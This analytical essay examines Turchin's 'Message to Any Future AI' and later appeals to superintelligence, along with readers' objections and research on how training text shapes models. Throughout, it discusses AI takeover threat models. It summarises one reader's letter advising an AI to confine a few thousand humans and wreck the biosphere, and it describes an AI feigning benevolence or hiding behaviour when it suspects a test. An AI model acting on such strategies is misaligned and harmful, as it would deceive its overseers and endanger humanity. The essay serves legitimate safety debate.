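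The danger humans pose is a stronger motive for killing them than their atoms. Turchin says that being switched off would be a billion times worse for a Young AI than going without our atoms. But he argues that an AI that human weapons can harm would probably endanger itself by trying to kill everyone. While it depends on human electricity and factories, killing everyone would shut down its own computers, and a failed attempt would make people fight harder. Once human weapons can't harm it, it has no need to kill anyone. For example, even nuclear weapons couldn't destroy an AI that had become a cloud of nanobots in the ocean. Turchin thinks the period in which an AI is vulnerable but no longer needs people will be very short, and may not exist. Until it is safe, it can get what it wants by selling people treatments for ageing.

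This period could be longer than Turchin expects. An AI might run on ordinary data centres that robots maintain and power. It wouldn't need humans, but a missile could still destroy it. This situation seems at least as likely as nanobots in the ocean, and it could last for years. Humans might also build a second AI, which could be dangerous even to an AI that no missile can reach. Turchin could answer that the first AI only needs to take away our weapons and computers. That is a fair point, but disarming people this way may be harder than killing them.

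Greenblatt also thinks that an AI might kill many people because doing so would make a takeover easier, and that a very slight wish to keep humans alive probably wouldn't prevent this. He guesses that if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He describes his notes as low-effort, so these numbers are rough.

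### Is a low cost enough?

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) argues against a simpler conclusion that some people draw from the size of space, that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because they will have so much else to use. An AI with a Dyson sphere would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77, but he won't send you that money because he has no interest in doing so.

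Yudkowsky doesn't think trade would save us either. The law of comparative advantage shows that a country can gain by trading with another that is worse at producing everything, but that result depends on the assumption that both countries will go on existing. When cars replaced horses, a horse's work might no longer pay for its hay, and its owner could send it to the glue factory. To survive through trade, humans would similarly have to produce more from their sunlight than an AI could from the same sunlight. This is a serious problem for Turchin's garbage sorters, but less of one for people as a source of historical information, because the AI can't manufacture replacements for the originals.

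Readers on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's essay appeared as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. One thought a fairer comparison would be with someone whose company made $77 a year until Arnault took it over and built it into an empire, and who now asks to keep the $77 as a pension. Arnault might well agree, but he would do so out of human sympathy, which the AI in Yudkowsky's essay lacks. Some commenters doubted that premise, citing Paul Christiano's view that superintelligences might care about us slightly.

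Another reader argued that war usually costs more than trade, even between very unequal countries, so AIs might prefer to get rich under existing laws. Others replied that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone at almost no cost. And if AIs came to produce everything, they would only have to agree among themselves to stop supporting humans.

Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight. He argues that companies will train AIs to be relentless because they profit from AIs that keep working at hard problems. He says that if an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. A commenter gave the counterexample of HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex. It was trained only to win, so it doesn't try to finish quickly once a win is assured. This shows that an optimizer need not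 be relentless when it has nothing more to gain, though a paperclip maximizer always has more to gain.

Yudkowsky's essay leaves most of Turchin's letter unrefuted, because the letter accepts that the AI has no sympathy and offers it other reasons to spare humanity. One commenter asked whether an AI wouldn't put the chance of a simulated test far above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Turchin's estimate of 0.005 is about 11 million times higher. Yudkowsky doesn't need to answer this, because he says he is refuting only the claim that the size of the solar system will protect us. In their later piece, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI won't spare the 800 gigawatts that human bodies run on unless it cares for "that outcome or its consequences" more than for any other use of the power, and Turchin's whole case is about those consequences.

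According to a commenter on *The Sun is big*, Yudkowsky sometimes mentions the possibility that an AI will store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. Another participant compared humanity to an inherited work of art that costs a dollar a year to store and might one day attract a buyer.

A tiny share of the universe is still a great deal of matter. By the figures in Turchin's head-start calculation, a month's delay would mean losing trillions of stars. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and that this would usually be enough. A commenter replied that caring slightly about something doesn't lead to spending slightly on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI willing to give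 up a billionth of its resources, and that people have motives like this, since most wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

If an AI's reasons for sparing humans are purely instrumental, whether it should measure the sacrifice as a share of its resources depends on the reason. If killing humans might make it lose everything, its possible loss grows with its empire, so it should compare shares, and even a galaxy could be a small sacrifice. The value of sorted garbage, or of knowing more about the twenty-first century, doesn't grow in the same way, so it would justify giving up a galaxy only if it were worth as much as the galaxy.

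### Pascal's wager

An AI might refuse to consider remote possibilities with enormous stakes, since otherwise anyone could control it by inventing a terrible enough threat. Turchin replies that some of his probabilities are not remote, and people buy insurance against risks smaller than the 0.005 probability he assigns to the AI being in a testing simulation. This is a good answer if the AI accepts his estimates.

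It doesn't help his stranger arguments. In one, he appeals to an unpopular interpretation of quantum mechanics in which conscious observers cause the world to settle into a definite state. If humans are the only conscious observers, killing them all might stop the universe from working properly. Turchin wants the AI to give ideas like this a probability of about 0.001, and says he wouldn't rate them any higher himself.

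Opposite wagers may also cancel out. For example, Turchin suggests that without observers, empty space might decay into a different state more quickly, destroying everything. But he also cites a 2008 paper by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and James Dent, which he interprets as implying that observers speed up the decay. He argues that the risks still don't balance. Since the universe has survived being observed so far, he reasons, any harm from observers must be slow, while the harm from losing them could be fast. An AI that wanted to kill people could probably think of an equally ingenious argument for doing so.

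Turchin argues more generally that killing humans is irreversible and sparing them is not, so an AI with equally good reasons for both should spare them and wait. This argument works when the AI is uncertain about what humans may be good for, but not if they may switch it off tomorrow or if a simulator rewards AIs that kill early.

Turchin adds that sparing humanity means "just not taking any action", whereas Pascal's wager requires action. But building a habitat for ten billion people would also require action, and leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere would be difficult. Yudkowsky and Soares note that collectors closer to the Sun would naturally orbit faster than the Earth, so the gap wouldn't stay in place by itself, and that the collectors' waste heat would cook the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

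Turchin's many weak arguments add up, as he hopes, only if they offer the AI different benefits, and many of them don't. Simulators, alien AIs, aliens already watching the Earth, and God are powerful observers who might punish the AI. Because the AI can be destroyed only once, each extra observer matters only if the others don't exist or don't act. His 40 arguments come down to perhaps four: someone may be watching, people may be useful, a Young AI is safer if it cooperates, and its makers may know better than it does what its goals were meant to be.

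Turchin's search for reasons was also one-sided. He tells the AI to imagine as many more reasons to spare humanity as it can, but he names only two main reasons to kill people, danger and resources. Someone who looked as hard for more reasons to kill people would probably find some, and an AI would have to subtract their weight from that of the reasons to spare humanity before comparing the result with 10⁻¹¹.

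## How readers responded and whether an AI would listen

### An author with a stake

An early reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought an AI should distrust Turchin's arguments because someone who badly wants to live will argue against extermination whether or not the arguments are true. That makes the arguments weak evidence at best. Turchin answered that some of his messages don't depend on his being impartial. If he offers an AI ten paperclips for his life, his wish to live is evidence that he will keep the deal. The reader replied that Turchin might be bargaining in bad faith, and that he could choose even his questions to manipulate the AI. Turchin said that an AI should analyse an argument before discounting it, and that a strong motive may have helped him find better arguments.

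The objection has no force against claims that the AI can check, such as the Earth's mass, which doesn't depend on anyone's wish to survive. It has more force where the AI must rely on Turchin's judgement, as with his three probabilities for a testing simulation. The paperclip offer is somewhere in between. Wanting to live gives Turchin a reason to make the promise, but a reason to keep it only while the AI can still kill him. The AI could probably trust him for as long as it kept that power, just as a driver could trust Parfit's hitchhiker if the driver could always take him back to the desert.

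A reader on LessWrong asked why Turchin needed to spell the arguments out, when he could tell a rogue AI that there may be reasons for benevolence it hasn't considered and let it find the ones that would persuade it. Turchin answered that even three minutes is a long time for a Young AI in an arms race, and that an AI can't discover by thinking alone what humans have committed themselves to do. The reader liked the second point and suggested looking for more such commitments. Turchin listed three he already had: to put circuit breakers in every AI, to have a friendly AI simulate rogue ones, and to honour the AI Elf bargain.

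Commitments are the most useful thing a letter can add, but they inform an AI only if somebody has actually made them. A laboratory could make some of these three, and if it had a record of keeping its word, its announcement would be far more credible than Turchin's.

Another LessWrong reader wanted Turchin to appeal to loneliness and boredom, arguing that any advanced mind goes insane without enough outside input and that an AI would regret losing us. That argument might persuade an AI with something like curiosity, but a paperclip maximizer would mind being bored only if boredom led it to make fewer paperclips.

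### The messenger

Turchin's claims about himself make it harder to take his word. In version 0.79, he gives a list of claims and says that at least one is true. The list includes that he is the only player in the simulation, that he is the only source of consciousness, and that he has a hidden part of the message. The last could easily be true, so he may not be lying when he says that at least one is. But he also claims that he can provide infinite utility to any AI that spends some of its resources on benevolence, and that he holds the key to infinite negative utility for any AI that doesn't. He says he knows a secret that would help most unaligned AIs, which they can learn only by scanning his brain and asking the copy.

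An AI could ignore all this and still check Turchin's arithmetic, but the parts of the letter that rest on his word become less credible. These include the offers and commitments he used to answer the charge of bias. For example, a promise of ten paperclips is harder to believe from someone who has also promised infinitely many.

The claims don't protect the AI from impostors either, because a later prophet could repeat Turchin's declaration that all future "simulation prophets" are phony. Turchin later commented on someone else's letter to AI, saying he did not endorse it and citing his earlier declaration that only he could authorise such messages. A reader compared this to Moses forbidding anyone to add to God's word, after which came Christianity, Islam and Mormonism.

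### Two outside opinions

In 2021 proto.life asked two people outside the forums what they thought. Stephen Holler, a physicist at Fordham University, objected to the instruction that a benevolent AI should ignore the letter, because it assumes that the AI can interpret a text as people do and can tell whether it is itself benevolent. The first half of this objection is out of date, since language models now read long documents and act on what is in them, but the second half still holds. Holler also thought that an AI that knew humans were only code would have no compelling reason to spare them. This misses Turchin's argument that the AI should worry about what the simulators will do to it, whether or not simulated people matter.

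Paul Shepherd, who founded the chatbot company We Build Bots, said that we should persuade humans now, "so that we're not in a position of bargaining with AIs". Turchin would probably agree, since he ranks messages below every other defence.

### The 2023 appeal

In March 2023, James Miller, the economist who wrote *Singularity Rising*, published the most direct successor to Turchin's letter on LessWrong, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, 2023). He wrote it with Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller. They credit Turchin in footnotes for much of the material, including option value, the simulation test, the opinion of aliens, negotiation and how little an AI would give up by sparing people. Turchin endorsed their letter and thought it better suited to the general public.

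The main change is in manner. The four authors say please, apologise for taking up processing power, and claim no special powers. Turchin speaks of "our commitment" to install circuit breakers, but the four say they have installed nothing, though somebody else may have. They promise that if they ever have power over a simulated superintelligence that respects humans, they will treat it kindly, and they admit they can't promise this for civilization. An AI has more reason to believe a modest promise when the people making it state its limits.

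They dropped nearly all the philosophical landmines, keeping only a suggestion that the AI set its paperclip counter to infinity, declare victory and shut down. They also added arguments:

- An AI that takes human property may find that other AIs no longer trust it to respect theirs.
- An AI spreading through space will create distant agents that it can't fully control, and it would be safer if there were a norm against killing one's creators.
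- An AI that believes it shares human values and still wants to kill everyone may have dropped a minus sign somewhere.

Checking the minus sign is sensible and takes the AI almost no effort. The argument for checking it is also one of the few in either letter that could help with an AI that wrongly believes it is benevolent, the kind Turchin thought no message would reach.

Several readers disliked the tone. One compared it to a frightened dog whimpering at its master and occasionally baring its teeth. Another asked Bing's chatbot for an opinion, and it replied that an AI might interpret some of the reasons as threats or blackmail. The reader asked the authors to remove anything that could be read that way. This would be hard, because the argument from a testing simulation depends on something bad happening to an AI that fails the test. The authors could still have relied more on rewards,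 as Matolcsi did with his ten planets.

Another reader worried that telling an AI it may be in a simulation would encourage deception. An AI that behaves well because it suspects a test has a reason to hide what it would otherwise do until it is sure it isn't being tested, so its makers would learn less from their tests. This hardly matters for an AI that has already escaped human control, since a long pretence is better for humans than an immediate attack. The risk is greater for an AI still in development, which is when Turchin would like researchers to show it the text.

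One critic also attacked the idea that sparing humanity would impress aliens. The critic imagined the AI meeting a friendly AI built by intelligent octopuses. The first AI could invent tentacled creators that the octopuses would like better than humans, manufacture some, and present them as the creators it had spared. The critic added that if an AI could prove mathematically that it would cooperate, using a fraction of a joule, it wouldn't need to preserve anyone. Turchin replied that the octopuses might already know about us from our radio signals, which travel at the speed of light and so stay ahead of any AI that might try to fake them. He suggested deliberately sending more signals, like a crime victim shouting the attacker's name out of the window. This would make the past harder to falsify, but it doesn't answer the objection that a mathematical proof would make sparing humanity unnecessary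 as a signal.

### Kept alive, but how?

Another LessWrong user answered the 2023 appeal argument by argument, in a letter of advice to an AI that wants its freedom. The writer accepts that there may be good reasons to keep some humans but sees none to keep billions, just as people don't need a billion three-toed sloths to conserve the species. The writer therefore advises the AI to hold a few thousand people in a space station, where it can cut off life support or add sedatives to the air if they cause trouble, and perhaps to ruin the Earth's biosphere so that nobody can build a rival AI there. The writer adds that humans who eat meat have no right to expect better.

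The writer calls the simulation argument "just religion, targeted at AI", and says that an AI that gives in to it is certain to remain a servant, while one that takes the risk may become free. This would persuade only an AI that values freedom for its own sake, since a paperclip maximizer would weigh the odds. One reader made the better reply that an AI has grown up in simulations, so "it's still training, like it always was, is the null hypothesis". That history, which humans don't share, gives an AI a more ordinary reason to suspect a test than Bostrom's argument does.

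The space station is a more serious problem for Turchin because it would satisfy most of his instrumental reasons for sparing humanity. A reader of the 2023 appeal declined to vote on it for a similar reason. The reader wrote that nothing in the appeal clearly encourages an AI to maintain lives worth living, so it might reduce the risk of extinction only by raising the risk of enormous suffering.

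Turchin replies to part of this in version 0.79. He argues that a paperclip maximizer might preserve humans to trade them to aliens or to the owners of the simulation, and that torturing them would ruin the trade. He sees only one instrumental use for torture, blackmailing a benevolent AI, which requires that one exist. But his letter asks benevolent AIs to fight rogue ones through simulations, and he conceded on LessWrong that in such a war the rogues might torture humans to gain a bargaining advantage. He could only hope that benevolence would be less demanding for everyone.

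In his reply, Turchin also assumes that the buyer cares how the humans feel. A buyer who wanted historical information would accept prisoners in fair health. When the critic who brought up octopuses asked whether kind aliens were more likely than sadistic ones, Turchin said that benevolence was a Schelling point, a choice that strangers settle on without communicating because it stands out. The critic thought he had misunderstood the term, and it is hard to see why aliens would acquire their goals by trying to match those of strangers.

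### Two later letters

In *Epistle to the Successor*, Chakrabarti (2025) revised the 2023 appeal, copying some sections word for word. He asks the AI to spare the Earth's living environment as well as its people, and writes of "Replacing" humans instead of killing them. He also tries to argue from a position that isn't centred on humans. He admits humanity's poor record with weaker creatures, but points in mitigation to campaigns against factory farming and slavery. He suggests that humans may be the only beings who generate meaning as well as process information, and that an AI might find it useful to keep a different kind of mind around.

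Chakrabarti even allows that the AI may have good, impartial arguments that humans should give way to it, and that his own letter may reflect humans' bias toward their own existence. This fair-minded concession would be odd in a letter to a paperclip maximizer, but it suits an AI that cares about being right. Such an AI might take a letter more seriously if its writers were willing to lose the argument.

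The other letter, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, is light in tone but changes Turchin's case significantly. In it, Miller and Turchin address an AI that they think is already running our world. They argue that we live suspiciously close to the creation of superintelligence, and that a paperclip maximizer would simulate such moments to learn what other AIs it may meet in space. They ask it to keep the simulation going and make humans cleverer, so that we can look for its blind spots. As an example of a blind spot, they cite a finding that programs like AlphaZero, which play Go at a superhuman level, blunder when someone adds one or two meaningless stones to the board.

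In *Message to Any Future AI*, the paperclip maximizer is being tested, and it should behave well in case the examiner cares about humans. If the examiner is also a paperclip maximizer, and is only collecting statistics, it has no obvious reason to punish an AI that kills everyone. Miller and Turchin suggest that the examiner may be in a simulation too, and may have to impress whoever runs it. But a rogue AI that read both letters could fairly conclude that Turchin now doubts that friendly civilizations run most of the simulations. That would lower the probability his main argument depends on.

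### Reading the letter

Turchin assumed in 2017 that an AI would seek out writing about AI. That is now easy to accept, since AI agents search the web and one looking for the letter could find it in seconds. It is harder to tell whether reading it would change anything.

The critic who brought up octopuses put the chance that such letters have much effect at 0%, to the nearest per cent. Turchin, whose letter gives 1%, said 1% to 10%, and added that he knew of no AI safety project with better prospects, except perhaps starting a nuclear war. The critic conceded that the reasoning about trade with aliens might be correct, but argued that a letter would matter only if an AI clever enough to wipe out humanity failed to think of this reasoning itself and then recognised it as correct when reading it. Turchin agreed about a superintelligence, but replied that a letter could influence a Young AI,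 whose thinking is still limited.

Turchin has a point here, because following an argument is often much easier than thinking of it. But language models learn from a great deal of human writing, including the simulation argument, Pascal's wager and many stories about AIs that kill everyone. A Young AI built from such a model would have most of Turchin's ideas before it read his letter, though a reminder at the right moment might still help.

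### Learning from the letter

A text can also affect an AI by being part of its training data. In version 0.79, Turchin mentions this as a second way to put something into an AI, "to 'contaminate' the training dataset with the needed bias", or to train an existing model further on ethical texts. The 2023 appeal invited readers to share copies for this purpose. Training differs from persuasion because it adjusts a language model's internal numbers to predict the next piece of text. The model may learn to imitate a letter without accepting its claims, or it may pick up from the letter an idea of how AIs usually behave.

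Five years after version 0.7 appeared, a LessWrong reader wondered whether it had got into any training data. Another pointed to lists of what the datasets contain. The Pile, a large public dataset released in 2020, includes papers from PhilPapers, and Turchin said he had put the letter there before 2021. An early version may therefore be in The Pile, but the compilers may have collected their papers before he uploaded the letter, or failed to extract its text. Version 0.79 can't be there because it dates from September 2021.

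A reader then tested ChatGPT by telling it that Turchin had written an article called "Message to any" and letting it continue. It completed the title as a message about how to be kind to the future, and described an essay urging people to preserve knowledge, protect the diversity of life, think in long time scales and be open to new ideas. The reader joked that ChatGPT knew the letter but had inverted it. ChatGPT probably made up an essay instead, to fit the first three words of the title. The letter could still have been in its training data, since a model can easily fail to recall a document that appeared there only once or twice.

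There is better evidence about training text in general. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on data with different amounts of writing about AI. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AIs made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

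In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

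These results support Turchin's fear that writing about dangerous AI could help to produce it. They are less encouraging about his remedy, because his letter is itself largely about an AI that wants to kill everyone. In version 0.79, the section "It is better to cooperate with humans in taking over the world" mentions that a paperclip maximizer could pretend to be benevolent forever while secretly building paperclips in remote space. This may do some good as an argument to an AI already at large, but as training text it describes an AI deceiving its makers. Turchin also argues for good behaviour mostly by appealing to the AI's self-interest, whereas the training in *Teaching Claude Why* was about ethics.

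The letter is also very short compared with a training set. It runs to about 40 pages, or perhaps 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which would be one part in 400 million of a 10-trillion-token training set. Developers can add as many documents as they like and check the results, but even they have trouble producing lasting changes in a model. Anthropic's interpretability team, in Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), cautioned that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

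All these experiments concern models whose character is still forming, and they measure the effect of many documents on behaviour in tests. Turchin is writing to an AI that already has a fixed goal and has escaped. Researchers could test something slightly closer to that case by giving an AI agent a goal indifferent to humans, letting it take over a simulated world, and putting the letter among its files in half the runs. But that agent really would be in a simulation that tested how it treated people, so the letter would be accurate about its situation. If the letter persuaded it, we would learn little about how an AI with good evidence that it was in the real world would respond.
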